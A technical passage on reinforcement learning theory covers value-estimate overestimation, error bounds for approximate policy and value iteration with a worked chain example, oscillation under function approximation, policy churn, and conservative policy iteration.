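The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defends pessimism because underestimation may slow improvement, whereas overestimation leads the actor towards actions that only appear valuable. The sup-norm bound depends on the size of the error and not its sign, but this asymmetry is still plausible when there are many actions. Underestimating the best action usually means choosing a runner-up that may be nearly as good, while a single large overestimate can cause the greedy step to select the worst action.

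Recent work still finds overestimation in standard algorithms. Double DQN, the usual deep-learning version of double Q-learning, trains only one network and uses a delayed copy of it as the second critic, so their errors remain correlated. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) trained two Q-functions that bootstrap from each other and learn from different minibatches. Across 57 Atari games, their algorithm overestimated less than Double DQN and outperformed it on 47. It also updates its networks half as often per step of play, so the wins can't be attributed to the lower bias alone.

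*Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning* (Lee, 2026) derives separate convergence rates for positive and negative errors. The guarantee for negative errors is sharper because maximisation can amplify positive ones. Both rates are upper bounds, so an individual run may behave differently.

Several remedies change how many critics the label uses. *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning* (2026) reviews averaging over several critics, which reduces the variance that contributes to the bias, and taking their minimum, which lowers the estimate. Neither correction suits every state, because the bias depends on the local noise and gaps, so *ADDQ* (2025) adjusts the strength of the correction locally.

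### Large errors behind small averages

These corrections all deal with noise of roughly similar size across actions. But a critic can also be accurate almost everywhere and badly wrong about one action that is rare in the data. In the one-state example, suppose instead that A gives a reward of 1 and B gives 0, so their true Q-values are 10 and 9. If B is one in 10,000 choices in the data, and the critic is exact for A but overestimates B by 1.5, its root-mean-square error on the data is 0.015. But the greedy policy always chooses B and gets no reward.

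Yao and colleagues bound the loss of the final policy for continuous actions. Their bound includes a term for how much the critic's average error can distort the greedy step's choice of action. It assumes that every neighbourhood of radius $h$ in the action space receives at least a share $ch^q$ of the sampled actions, and it depends on this coverage through the constants $c$ and $q$.

The argument is simplest for a single state. If the critic overestimates some action by $H$, and its error changes at a limited rate from one action to the next, then it also overestimates the neighbouring actions, out to a distance proportional to $H$. The data must contain some of those neighbours, so the mean squared error $\varepsilon_Q^2$ is at least of order $H^2\cdot cH^q$, and $H$ is at most about $(\varepsilon_Q^2/c)^{1/(q+2)}$.

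For actions between 0 and 1, uniform sampling gives $q=1$ and a hidden overestimate of order $\varepsilon_Q^{2/3}$. If the sampling density falls linearly to zero at one end, as $2(1-a)$ does, then $q=2$ and the overestimate is of order $\varepsilon_Q^{1/2}$. Reducing the root-mean-square error a hundredfold shrinks the possible overestimate about 22-fold with uniform sampling and 10-fold with the linear density.

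In the full bound, the exponent is also divided by the dimension of the state. With a four-dimensional state and two-dimensional actions, the exponent is 1/8 even if the sampling density is positive everywhere, and the same hundredfold reduction shrinks the term by a factor of only 1.8. These are upper bounds for smooth problems, and Yao and colleagues' algorithm came close to the optimum in a simple simulated example. Even so, the average error measured in training is weak evidence about the error at the one action the greedy step will pick.

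## How errors build up over repeated greedy steps

When a critic $\hat V$ lies within $\varepsilon$ of the current policy's true values, one greedy step can lower the policy's value by up to $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. Approximate policy iteration (API) takes such a step in every round, making $\pi_{k+1}$ greedy for an estimate $\hat V_k$ of $V^{\pi_k}$. Simply adding up the worst drop over many rounds gives a total that grows without limit, but the loss itself stays bounded, as Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis proved in 1996. If $\|\hat V_k-V^{\pi_k}\|_\infty\le\varepsilon$ in every round, then

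$$\limsup_{k\to\infty}\|V^*-V^{\pi_k}\|_\infty\ \le\ \frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

The left-hand side is the highest level that the loss keeps coming back to, however long the algorithm runs. The loss need not settle.

### Where the two horizon factors come from

The proof tracks the worst-state loss $L_k=\|V^*-V^{\pi_k}\|_\infty$ from one round to the next. The textbook chapter *Contractive Models* gives it for costs, and with rewards it runs as follows. The analysis of a single greedy step already supplies two inequalities, which hold in every state:

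$$T^{\pi_{k+1}}V^{\pi_k}\ \ge\ TV^{\pi_k}-2\gamma\varepsilon,\qquad V^{\pi_{k+1}}\ \ge\ V^{\pi_k}-\frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

The inequality on the left covers an agent that takes one action from the new policy and then returns to the old one. To cover an agent that stays with the new policy, apply $T^{\pi_{k+1}}$ to both sides of the other inequality, which shrinks its error term by a factor of $\gamma$:

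$$V^{\pi_{k+1}}=T^{\pi_{k+1}}V^{\pi_{k+1}}\ \ge\ T^{\pi_{k+1}}V^{\pi_k}-\frac{2\gamma^2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}\ \ge\ TV^{\pi_k}-2\gamma\varepsilon-\frac{2\gamma^2\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}\ =\ TV^{\pi_k}-\frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma}.$$

Subtracting this from $V^*=TV^*$ and using the contraction property gives

$$L_{k+1}\ \le\ \gamma L_k+\frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma},\qquad\text{and so}\qquad L_k\ \le\ \gamma^kL_0+(1-\gamma^k)\,\frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

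One factor of $1/(1-\gamma)$ arises because the new policy can repeat its mistake at every step of a run. The other arises because loss carries over between rounds. Each round's loss is at most $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ plus $\gamma$ times the previous round's loss, and the carried-over amounts form a geometric series.

| Rounds completed | Multiplier on ε at γ = 0.9 | Multiplier on ε at γ = 0.99 |
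|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18 | 198 |
| 10 | 117 | 1,893 |
| 100 | 180 | 12,553 |
| Limit | 180 | 19,800 |

No loss can exceed the value range, so the limiting bound is informative only if the critic's error is below 0.56% of that range at $\gamma=0.9$ and 0.005% at $\gamma=0.99$. Few learned critics are that accurate in every state. Stopping early reduces the multiplier on the error but leaves the term $\gamma^kL_0$ large. After ten rounds at $\gamma=0.99$, that term is still 90% of the initial loss.

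The greedy step can have an error of its own, for example because there are too many actions to search. If the chosen action falls short of the best one-step lookahead value by up to $\xi$, then $2\gamma\varepsilon$ becomes $\xi+2\gamma\varepsilon$ throughout the proof, and the limit is

$$\frac{\xi+2\gamma\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}.$$

If the critic's Q estimate is within $\varepsilon$ of $Q^{\pi_k}$, $2\varepsilon$ replaces $2\gamma\varepsilon$ in the proof, so the multipliers rise slightly, to 200 and 20,000.

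The errors need not be equal either. If the critic's error is $\varepsilon_j$ in round $j$, unrolling the recursion gives

$$L_k\ \le\ \gamma^kL_0+\frac{2\gamma}{1-\gamma}\sum_{j=0}^{k-1}\gamma^{k-1-j}\varepsilon_j.$$

At $\gamma=0.9$, an error of 1 in a single round can add as much as 18 to the next policy's loss, but at most 6.3 to the loss ten rounds after that. Guestrin, Koller and colleagues (2011), in *Efficient Solution Algorithms for Factored MDPs*, prefer a sum that gives older errors less weight in this way, with residuals as the errors. A few policies may be much harder to evaluate than the rest, and a bound based on the worst error treats every round as having an error that large.

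### Value iteration has the same bound

Approximate value iteration does not maintain a policy while it runs. Each round replaces $\hat V_k$ with a $\hat V_{k+1}$ within $\varepsilon$ of $T\hat V_k$. By the contraction property, $\|\hat V_{k+1}-V^*\|_\infty\le\gamma\|\hat V_k-V^*\|_\infty+\varepsilon$, so in the limit $\hat V_k$ is within $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ of $V^*$. By the bound of Singh and Yee, a policy that is greedy for such an estimate loses at most $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times that distance, which again gives a bound of $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$.

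The two methods define $\varepsilon$ differently, though. In API it is the error in estimating a policy's long-run value, while in value iteration it is the error in fitting a single backup. A poor greedy step also does less harm in value iteration, adding only $\xi/(1-\gamma)$, because the value estimates don't depend on the policies.

Modified policy iteration lies between value iteration and policy iteration because it applies $T^{\pi}$ a fixed number of times instead of evaluating the policy fully. *Tight Performance Bounds for Approximate Modified Policy Iteration with Non-Stationary Policies* (Lesner and Scherrer, 2018) gives a bound whose limit doesn't depend on the number of applications. Policy iteration usually needs far fewer rounds than value iteration when both are exact, but its guarantee is no better once there are errors.

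This analysis assumes that one $\varepsilon$ bounds the error in every round, which a fitting method may not guarantee. *Contractive Models* gives a two-state example. Both states lead to the second and every reward is zero, so both true values are zero. The critic can represent only pairs of the form $(w,2w)$, which include the correct answer $(0,0)$. One backup turns $(w,2w)$ into $(2\gamma w,2\gamma w)$, and a least-squares fit with equal weights on the states then gives $w'=1.2\gamma w$. At $\gamma=0.9$, $w$ grows by 8% per round and reaches about 2,200 times its starting size after 100 rounds. The fitting error grows with it, so no finite $\varepsilon$ covers every round and the bound does not apply.

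### A chain that attains the bound

Example 6.4 in Bertsekas and Tsitsiklis's 1996 book is a problem on which API does as badly as the bound allows. *On the Use of Non-Stationary Policies for Stationary Infinite-Horizon Markov Decision Processes* (Scherrer and Lesner, 2012) restates the example and shows that the same problem attains the bound for value iteration.

The states are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. State 1 leads only to itself, with zero reward. In every other state $i$, the agent can move left to $i-1$ for zero reward or stay for the negative reward

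$$r_i=-2\varepsilon\,\frac{\gamma-\gamma^i}{1-\gamma}.$$

Moving left is always optimal, and every optimal value is zero. At $\gamma=0.9$, the rewards for staying in states 2, 3, 4 and 5 are $-1.8\varepsilon$, $-3.42\varepsilon$, $-4.88\varepsilon$ and $-6.19\varepsilon$, and they approach $-18\varepsilon$ further along the chain. (Adding $18\varepsilon$ to every reward would make them all nonnegative without changing any comparison between policies.)

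Suppose API starts with the optimal policy, $\pi_1$. In round $k$ the critic's estimate is $\varepsilon$ too low in state $k$, $\varepsilon$ too high in the neighbouring state $k+1$, and exact in every other state.

In round 1, the critic gives state 1 the value $-\varepsilon$ and state 2 the value $+\varepsilon$. From state 2, moving left has an estimated value of $0.9\times(-\varepsilon)=-0.9\varepsilon$, and staying has the same estimated value, $-1.8\varepsilon+0.9\varepsilon=-0.9\varepsilon$. Because the actions tie, API may choose to stay. If it does, the new policy $\pi_2$ earns $-1.8\varepsilon$ at every step from state 2, for a total discounted loss of $18\varepsilon$.

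In round 2, the true value of $\pi_2$ is $-18\varepsilon$ in state 2 and $0.9\times(-18\varepsilon)=-16.2\varepsilon$ in state 3, because an agent that moves left from state 3 gets stuck in state 2. The critic's estimates for these states are $-19\varepsilon$ and $-15.2\varepsilon$. In state 3, moving left and staying therefore have the same estimated value, since $0.9\times(-19\varepsilon)$ and $-3.42\varepsilon-13.68\varepsilon$ both equal $-17.1\varepsilon$. In state 2, the greedy policy goes back to moving left, because the critic correctly values state 1 at zero. If the tie in state 3 is broken in favor of staying, API corrects the error in state 2 but introduces a larger one in state 3.

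The table continues the calculation, with all values in units of $\varepsilon$.

| Round k | Where π_k wrongly stays | Critic's value of state k | Critic's value of state k+1 | Moving left from k+1 | Staying in k+1 | Loss of π_{k+1} in state k+1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | nowhere | −1 | 1 | −0.9 | −0.9 | 18 |
| 2 | state 2 | −19 | −15.2 | −17.1 | −17.1 | 34.2 |
| 3 | state 3 | −35.2 | −29.8 | −31.7 | −31.7 | 48.8 |
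| 4 | state 4 | −49.8 | −42.9 | −44.8 | −44.8 | 61.9 |

The pattern continues because the rewards satisfy $r_{k+1}=\gamma r_k-2\gamma\varepsilon$. With exact values, staying in state $k+1$ would look worse than moving left by $2\gamma\varepsilon$ in every round. The critic's two errors take $\gamma\varepsilon$ away from moving and add $\gamma\varepsilon$ to staying, which closes the gap exactly. Dividing the reward equation by $1-\gamma$ turns it into

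$$\text{new loss}=\gamma\times\text{old loss}+\frac{2\gamma\varepsilon}{1-\gamma},$$

which is the recursion from the proof with equality in place of the inequality. Both horizon factors are visible here. The agent pays for staying at every step, and the old policy was already bad in state $k+1$ because its path led into the previous trap.

After 22 rounds the loss is $162\varepsilon$, and it approaches $180\varepsilon$ as the chain gets longer. Rewards lie between $-18\varepsilon$ and 0, so $180\varepsilon$ is also the full range of possible values. An error of 0.56% of that range, in two states per round, is eventually enough to cause almost the largest possible loss.

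The ties are not essential. If staying costs slightly less in every state, staying is API's only greedy action in state $k+1$, and the loss can still come arbitrarily close to the bound.

### What tightness means in practice

The chain example shows that no smaller constant holds for API on every problem and for every sequence of errors up to $\varepsilon$. Accounting for the number of rounds doesn't allow a smaller constant either, because Lesner and Scherrer show that the finite-round version of the bound can hold with equality in every round. A better guarantee needs either a further assumption or a different algorithm, such as Scherrer and Lesner's, which uses policies that rotate through several past greedy policies.

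A tight bound doesn't mean that API usually does this badly. The chain's rewards are tuned to the size of the critic's error, and the error has to move forward one state each round, with the right sign in both places. There is no particular reason to expect a critic fitted to data to err in this pattern. Bertsekas (2018), in *Feature-Based Aggregation and Deep Reinforcement Learning*, writes that experiments suggest the bounds are "often conservative", and that a few rounds often achieve most of the eventual improvement.

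API has also performed poorly in case studies on the game Tetris, possibly because it oscillated between poor policies (Bertsekas, 2011, *Approximate policy iteration*). Bertsekas also warns that a more accurate critic need not produce a better greedy policy on a given problem. The experimental results are therefore a reason not to use the bound to predict performance, but they don't provide a guarantee to replace it.

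The loss bound is smaller if API converges. If it reaches a policy $\pi$ that is greedy for its own critic, then $\pi_{k+1}=\pi_k=\pi$, and the first inequality in the proof becomes $V^\pi\ge TV^\pi-2\gamma\varepsilon$. The policy's value then nearly satisfies the optimality equation, and its loss is at most $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. At $\gamma=0.99$, the multiplier on $\varepsilon$ falls from 19,800 to 198.

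*Contractive Models* extends this bound to policies that have almost stopped changing. If the current policy's actions are within $\zeta$ of the greedy ones in every state, as measured by the critic's one-step lookahead, the policy loses at most $(\zeta+2\gamma\varepsilon)/(1-\gamma)$. API can also cycle forever, in which case these two bounds may not help.

The gap between theory and practice is widest when $\gamma$ is close to 1. Dividing a discounted loss by the effective horizon gives a loss per step, which approaches the loss in long-run average reward as $\gamma$ approaches 1. But the API bound divided by the horizon is $2\gamma\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, which goes to infinity in the same limit.

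Murthy, Moharrami and Srikant (2023), in *Performance Bounds for Policy-Based Average Reward Reinforcement Learning Algorithms*, obtain a finite bound by assuming that under every policy the agent can get from any state to any other. Let $p>0$ be a lower limit on the long-run share of time that any policy spends in any state. For a version of API designed for average reward, the loss per step is eventually at most

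$$\frac{(1+p)\,\xi+2\varepsilon}{p},$$

where $\varepsilon$ now bounds the error in relative values, which compare each state with a fixed reference state.

The assumption excludes the chain, where no action leads right. Murthy and colleagues note that one can usually satisfy it with little loss by occasionally taking random actions, though this would not help in the chain. The resulting bound depends on $p$, which cannot exceed $1/n$ in a problem with $n$ states. With 1,000 states, the multiplier on $\varepsilon$ is at least 2,000, and it is much larger if some policy rarely visits even one state.

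### Checking a finished policy

The bounds so far assume a limit on errors that nobody can observe directly, since measuring $\varepsilon$ requires the true values. Once training has stopped, a model of the problem allows a more direct check. Take the final critic $\hat V$, let $\pi$ be greedy for it, and compute the largest Bellman residual, $\delta=\|T\hat V-\hat V\|_\infty$. Both $V^*$ and $V^\pi$ lie within $\gamma\delta/(1-\gamma)$ of $T\hat V$, so

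$$\|V^*-V^\pi\|_\infty\ \le\ \frac{2\gamma\delta}{1-\gamma}.$$

Guestrin and colleagues credit this bound to Williams and Baird's *Tight Performance Bounds on Greedy Policies Based on Imperfect Value Functions* (1994). It tightens the earlier bound of $2\delta/(1-\gamma)$ by a factor of $\gamma$. The bound holds regardless of the run's history or the algorithm that produced the critic.

At $\gamma=0.99$, a residual of 0.01 guarantees a loss of at most 1.98. The general API bound gives the same guarantee before the run only if the critic is within 0.0001 of the true values in every round.

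The sign of the residual is also useful. Suppose $T\hat V-\hat V$ lies between $m$ and $M$ in every state. One-sided inequalities like those in *Contractive Models* then bound the loss by $\gamma(M-m)/(1-\gamma)$. If a critic is too high by 1,000 everywhere and $\gamma=0.99$, the residual is $-10$ in every state. The first formula then gives a useless bound of 1,980, while the second correctly gives zero.

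Guestrin and colleagues built an API algorithm around this kind of check. It fits the critic with a linear program that minimises the largest residual under the current policy, rather than with least squares. If the run converges, the final policy is greedy for its own critic, so $T^\pi\hat V=T\hat V$ and the program's minimum equals $\delta$. The guarantee then requires no extra computation. The algorithm converged in all their experiments, on problems such as choosing which machine in a computer network to reboot.

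A check after the fact can still overestimate the loss, as it does in the chain. In round 2 the critic's value for state 2 is $-19\varepsilon$, while one step of lookahead gives the correct value, zero. The residual is therefore $19\varepsilon$, and the two formulas bound the loss of $\pi_3$ by $342\varepsilon$ and $188\varepsilon$. Both exceed the general API bound of $180\varepsilon$, and the actual loss is $34.2\varepsilon$. The critic was nearly exact for the policy it evaluated, but that policy was far from optimal, and the residual includes the improvement still available as well as the critic's error.

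The largest residual is also hard to compute, because it requires the expected next value for every action and a maximum over all states. Guestrin and colleagues could compute it for very large problems only because their states consisted of many variables, each of which depended directly on a few others. Sampled transitions give noisy residuals, and only for the states that the data cover.

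## Why greedy iteration can cycle or settle on a bad policy

The chain that attains the API bound needs errors placed by hand in a new pair of states each round, but an ordinary fitting method can produce equally damaging errors on its own. It fits the critic to the states that the current policy visits, while the greedy step also compares actions that lead to other states. The critic's values in those other states depend on shared parameters that were fitted to the visited ones.

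Perkins and Precup, in *A Convergent Form of Approximate Policy Iteration*, describe a feedback loop between the policy and the value estimates. A greedy policy is a discontinuous function of these estimates, because a tiny change in two nearly equal values can move all of a state's probability from one action to another. The agent then visits different states, the next fit weights those states most heavily, and the new estimates may be entirely different. If states share parameters, this loop can make approximate policy iteration cycle forever or settle on a bad policy.

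### Two policies that alternate

*Understanding the Pathologies of Approximate Policy Evaluation when Combined with Greedification* (Young and Sutton, 2020) gives very small examples. An agent starts in state A and goes left or right. Going left leads through B and D to the end of the episode, and going right leads there through C and E. Only the first choice matters, the first step gives no reward, and there is no discounting. B is worth 0 and C is worth 2, so right is the better choice.

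The critic uses state aggregation, with B and E sharing one value and C and D sharing another. In each round, API fits the values by least squares, weighting each state by how often the current policy visits it, and then picks the action whose next state has the higher value.

Suppose D is worth 1 and E is worth 3. The left policy visits B and D, and the critic fits both exactly, with 0 for B and 1 for D. C shares D's value, so going right looks worth 1 and going left 0, and the greedy step switches to right. The right policy visits C and E, and the critic fits both exactly again, with 2 for C and 3 for E. But B shares E's value, so going left now looks worth 3 and going right 2, and the greedy step switches back to left. The two policies alternate forever because each looks worse than the other when the critic is fitted to it.

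The fitting error is zero in every round on the states the agent visits after its first choice, so the training data do not show the problem. The worst-case loss bound still holds because the sup-norm error is 3.

Other values of D and E lead to other outcomes. The estimated value of going right under the left policy is the value of D, and the estimated value of going left under the right policy is the value of E. API therefore keeps the left policy if D is worth less than 0, and keeps the right policy if E is worth less than 2. The first three rows below are Young and Sutton's cases, and the last is harmless.

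| Value of D | Value of E | Left policy's fit: left, right | Right policy's fit: left, right | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 0, 1 | 3, 2 | Alternates forever |
| −1 | −1 | 0, −1 | −1, 2 | Keeps either policy |
| −1 | 3 | 0, −1 | 3, 2 | Always ends on left, the worst policy |
| 1 | 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 2 | Always ends on right, the best policy |

In the third row, API converges reliably but moves away from the best policy, even though a critic of this form can evaluate that policy without error. The loss is 2 in this example, but it has no upper limit, since adding 1,000 to the values of C and E raises it to 1,002 without changing any greedy choice.

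The first row also shows the discontinuity. If a policy goes right with probability $\rho$, the fitted values are $3\rho$ for left and $1+\rho$ for right. At $\rho=0.49$, right is ahead by 0.02, so the next policy always goes right. At $\rho=0.51$, left is ahead by 0.02, so the next policy always goes left.

### How much the weighting matters

*Policy Iteration for Factored MDPs* (Koller and Parr, 2000) shows the same alternation with smooth features. Four states stand in a row, and the two in the middle give a reward of 1. Each action moves the agent in the intended direction with probability 0.9 and in the opposite direction otherwise. The critic is a parabola in the state's position. Under the policy that always goes right, the agent spends 89% of its time in the rightmost state and about 0.1% in the leftmost. The fit therefore gives the left end very little weight, and the parabola curves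 upwards there, so the greedy policy always goes left. By symmetry, the next policy always goes right. Both policies collect a reward on about 11% of steps, while the best policy, which heads for the middle, collects one on 90%.

When Koller and Parr gave all four states equal weight, policy iteration reached the best policy in two rounds. Bertsekas describes a more general guarantee for aggregation methods that fix the weights in advance. These methods solve a smaller decision problem exactly, so they keep the monotonicity that makes exact policy iteration converge. Common temporal-difference methods, which fit the critic to bootstrapped labels, can lose this property. Bertsekas considers the lack of monotonicity the fundamental mathematical reason they oscillate.

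Fixed weights can stop the cycling without giving a good policy. In the third row of the table, equal weights give left a value of $(0+3)/2=1.5$ and right a value of $(2-1)/2=0.5$, so API still picks the worst policy.

### Where the parameters end up

The parameter space of a linear critic divides into regions, one for each greedy policy. Bertsekas uses this "greedy partition" to explain both oscillation and chattering. While the parameters stay in one region, the updates move them towards a fixed target, the solution for that region's policy. If the target lies inside the region, the algorithm can settle there. If the target for each of two neighbouring regions lies in the other, complete refits jump back and forth between them.

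An algorithm that takes small, shrinking steps may instead converge to the boundary between the regions while its greedy policy keeps switching. Bertsekas calls this chattering. In the first row of the table, both estimates equal 1.5 at the boundary point, which requires going right half of the time. The average return is then 1, halfway between the returns of the two policies.

Gordon's *Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation Converges to a Region* bounds how far the parameters can move in SARSA, which bootstraps from the action the agent actually takes next. Gordon had reported chattering in this algorithm in 1996. The bound assumes finitely many states and actions, a linear critic and decaying step sizes. It also assumes that the agent follows an ε-greedy policy (greedy apart from a fixed share of random actions) and changes its policy only between episodes.

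Under any one of these policies, the updates contract towards that policy's solution. Because there are finitely many such policies, one ball contains all their solutions. When the parameters are far outside this ball, the update under any of the policies moves them back towards it on average. The parameters therefore stay bounded, but they need not converge to a point. Gordon concedes that the bound is too loose to suggest that the learned values are useful.

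Gopalan and Thoppe (2022), in *Demystifying Approximate Value-based RL with ε-greedy Exploration*, describe the possible endpoints of linear Q-learning and SARSA more precisely. At a boundary between regions, they allow any weighted average of the neighbouring regions' update directions. This turns the discontinuous dynamics into a differential inclusion, an equation of motion that permits several velocities at one point. They prove that the algorithm's long-run behaviour follows this inclusion. The theorem assumes that states are drawn from the current policy's long-run distribution, that step sizes decay, that the features are linearly independent, and that a further condition keeps the parameters bounded. SARSA meets this last condition whenever the other assumptions hold, but Q-learning may not.

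Gopalan and Thoppe's first example has two states, two actions and a linear critic with two parameters that can represent $Q^*$ exactly. They ran a version of DQN (deep Q-network), with the linear critic in place of the network, three times from one starting point where the greedy policy was already optimal. One run converged to the optimal policy, one converged to a worse policy, and one ended up switching between two suboptimal policies. Being able to represent $Q^*$ was not enough, because in regions of parameter space with a different greedy policy, the targets are computed from that policy. In their second example, Q-learning always converged to the worst of the four deterministic policies. They also prove convergence to $Q^*$ under the same kind of sampling when each state-action pair has its own entry, so the discontinuity where the greedy policy changes does not cause these failures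 by itself.

Changing the policy gradually doesn't remove the problem either. Young and Sutton ran Q-learning and two actor-critic algorithms 30 times on each of their three examples. In the alternating example, Q-learning oscillated, while the actor-critics settled on random mixtures of left and right. In the worst-case example, all three algorithms consistently ended on the inferior policy. Q-learning first moved towards the better policy, then moved away from it as its estimates became more accurate for the states it was visiting.

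They also trained DQN agents on versions of the examples in which each state had its own input. Networks with four hidden units learned good policies in every example. Networks with two hidden units cannot represent all the values separately, and agents using them oscillated in the alternating example. In the worst-case example, 23 of 30 runs ended with estimates that favoured the worse policy, and the other 7 oscillated. But in the example with two stable policies, every small-network run eventually found the better one.

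This suggests that a large enough network can avoid the trouble, at least in small problems. But Young and Sutton argue that common benchmarks make the networks look better than they would in more complex environments. An Atari game typically occupies 2 to 4 kilobytes, while a leading agent may use more than 4,000. In more complex environments, the agent would be smaller than the environment. They also note that policy-gradient methods that use complete observed returns are an exception, because they follow an unbiased gradient of the return itself. The best representable policy is therefore always a fixed point, although the method may stop at a local optimum before reaching it.

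### Policy churn in deep networks

Greedy policies in deep reinforcement learning change far more often than practitioners expect. Schaul, Barreto and colleagues (2022), in *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn*, measured the share of states in which the highest-rated action changed after one gradient update. Across 15 Atari games, the average was about 9% for Double DQN and 6% for R2D2, a larger agent with a recurrent network. More than 50 practitioners had been asked how many updates it would take to change the action in 10% of states, and their median estimate was 1,000 updates rather than the roughly one that was measured.

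At that rate, an agent that makes ten million updates changes its preferred action about a million times in the average state. Value iteration and policy iteration on toy problems changed it about once per state over the whole run. Most of the changes in deep networks cannot be improvements, because churn remained around 5% per update late in training, when performance had stopped changing.

Schaul and colleagues consider deep learning with noisy updates the most likely cause of churn, since a batch of 32 transitions can alter the estimates in many unrelated states. Churn dropped sharply when they stopped training the deep layers and updated only a linear critic. It stayed high when they froze the data distribution partway through training, so the feedback loop between policy and data is not the main cause. It also stayed high when they replaced bootstrapped labels with complete returns,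 which removes the moving target. Small action gaps contribute too, since an algorithm that widens the gaps reduced churn substantially.

Churn therefore differs from the oscillation in the small examples, and it can also help the agent explore. Double DQN performed well in many games without deliberately random actions because its changing policy supplied enough variety. When the agent instead chose its actions using a rarely updated copy of the network, still without random actions, performance often collapsed. Refreshing that copy about every 1,000 updates preserved most of the benefit, so useful exploration needs much less churn than DQN produces.

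In actor-critic methods, both the actor and critic networks can churn. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) defines policy churn and value churn as unintended changes in each network's outputs for states outside the training batch. Changes in the critic affect what the actor learns, changes in the actor affect the policy the critic must evaluate, and together they bias later updates. Eshwar, Thoppe and colleagues stress in *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration Beyond the Tabular Case* (2025) that approximation errors can corrupt policy updates in this way even with unlimited data. Their remedy constrains the critic.

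### What smoother updates guarantee

Perkins and Precup remove the discontinuity. In their version of API, SARSA first learns a linear critic for the current policy until the parameters converge. An improvement rule $\Gamma$ then turns the estimates into a new policy. The rule must give every action at least some fixed probability, and it must be Lipschitz continuous with a constant $c$:

$$\|\Gamma(\hat Q_1)-\Gamma(\hat Q_2)\|\le c\,\|\hat Q_1-\hat Q_2\|.$$

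If $c$ is small enough for the problem, the policies converge to the same limit from any starting policy. The proof shows that similar policies have similar long-run state distributions, and hence similar fitted Q-values, so $\|\hat Q_{\pi_1}-\hat Q_{\pi_2}\|\le K\|\pi_1-\pi_2\|$ for some constant $K$. The minimum action probability keeps $K$ finite. One round of API then multiplies the distance between two policies by at most $cK$, so it is a contraction if $cK<1$. The greedy rule has no finite $c$, because an arbitrarily small change in the estimates can switch the action. Neither does the ε-greedy rule, and *Finite-Sample Analysis for SARSA with Linear Function Approximation* (2019) notes that Gordon's chattering example therefore doesn't contradict the theorem.

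A softmax policy is the standard smooth choice. It picks each action with probability proportional to $e^{\hat Q/\tau}$, where a higher temperature $\tau$ makes the probabilities more even. In the alternating example, the estimates for right and left differ by $1-2\rho$, so the next probability of going right is

$$\rho'=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(1-2\rho)/\tau}}.$$

The slope of this map has magnitude at most $1/(2\tau)$, so for $\tau$ above 0.5 the iteration is a contraction and converges to $\rho=0.5$. At $\tau=0.4$, the policy ends up alternating between going right about 14% and 86% of the time, unless it starts at $\rho=0.5$.

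The drawback is weaker exploitation. At $\tau=0.5$, the softmax policy takes an action that looks better by one unit only 88% of the time. Zhang, Tachet des Combes and Laroche (2022), in *On the Convergence of SARSA with Linear Function Approximation*, point out that the temperatures needed for convergence can make the policy nearly uniform when the estimates are bounded. The safe value of $c$ depends on transition probabilities and rewards that the agent usually doesn't know, so Perkins and Precup suggest starting with a large $c$ and lowering it whenever the contraction fails.

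Later proofs cover versions of SARSA that change the policy at every step instead of waiting for a complete evaluation, but convergence to a point still requires a small Lipschitz constant. Zhang and colleagues allow any Lipschitz constant, but they prove convergence only to a bounded region, for a version of SARSA that caps the size of the parameters.

Melo, Meyn and Ribeiro (2008), in *An Analysis of Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, give a related condition for linear Q-learning with a fixed data-collecting policy. Let $\Sigma_\pi$ be the average of $\phi\phi^\top$ over the actions in the data, where $\phi$ is an action's feature vector, and let $\Sigma^*_\pi(\theta)$ be the same average when the actions are greedy for parameters $\theta$. Q-learning converges if, for some $\eta>0$ and every $\theta$,

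$$\Sigma_\pi\ \ge\ 2(1+\eta)\gamma^2\,\Sigma^*_\pi(\theta).$$

If all actions have feature vectors of the same length, this condition can hold only for $\gamma$ below about 0.71. Melo and colleagues expect it to hold rarely in practice, but they draw the qualitative lesson that when $\gamma$ is near 1, data from one policy generalise safely only to greedy policies close to that one.

None of these results guarantees a good policy, as Perkins and Precup acknowledge for their own theorem. In the third row of the table, the estimated value of left is exactly 1 higher than that of right under every policy, so the softmax version converges after one round at any temperature. At $\tau=1$, it goes right 27% of the time and earns 0.54 on average. At $\tau=0.2$, it earns 0.01. No temperature does better than choosing left or right with equal probability, which would earn 1 on average.

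## Mixing the greedy policy with the old one

Smoothing the improvement rule can stop API from cycling, but it gives no assurance that the policy gets better. Conservative policy iteration (CPI) still computes an approximately greedy policy $\pi'$. It then estimates from fresh runs whether $\pi'$ would help, and if so it moves a small part of the way towards it:

$$\pi_{\text{new}}(a\mid s)=(1-\alpha)\,\pi(a\mid s)+\alpha\,\pi'(a\mid s).$$

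At every step, the agent follows $\pi'$ with probability $\alpha$ and $\pi$ otherwise. Setting $\alpha=1$ replaces $\pi$ with $\pi'$ entirely, as API does. Kakade and Langford proved that a small enough $\alpha$ always raises the expected return if $\pi'$ has a positive policy advantage, and they derived a threshold for $\alpha$ that guarantees this.

### One round of the algorithm

CPI assumes that the agent can restart from states drawn from a fixed restart distribution $\mu$, which can differ from the distribution $D$ of its starting states in actual use. This requires less than a simulator that can start from any state on request, but more than a single unbroken run of experience.

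Restarts matter because an agent may almost never reach the states where improvement is possible. One of Kakade and Langford's examples is a chain of length 50 in which two of the three actions lead away from the goal. An agent that acts at random from the far end needs about $10^{15}$ steps to reach the goal, so its data contain no sign of the reward. If $\mu$ covers the whole chain, some runs begin near the goal. In their second example, which has only two states, learning in one state reduces the share of time spent in the other from 20% to as little as $10^{-7}$, and a policy-gradient method (which adjusts a policy's parameters in the direction that raises return) barely improves for a long time.

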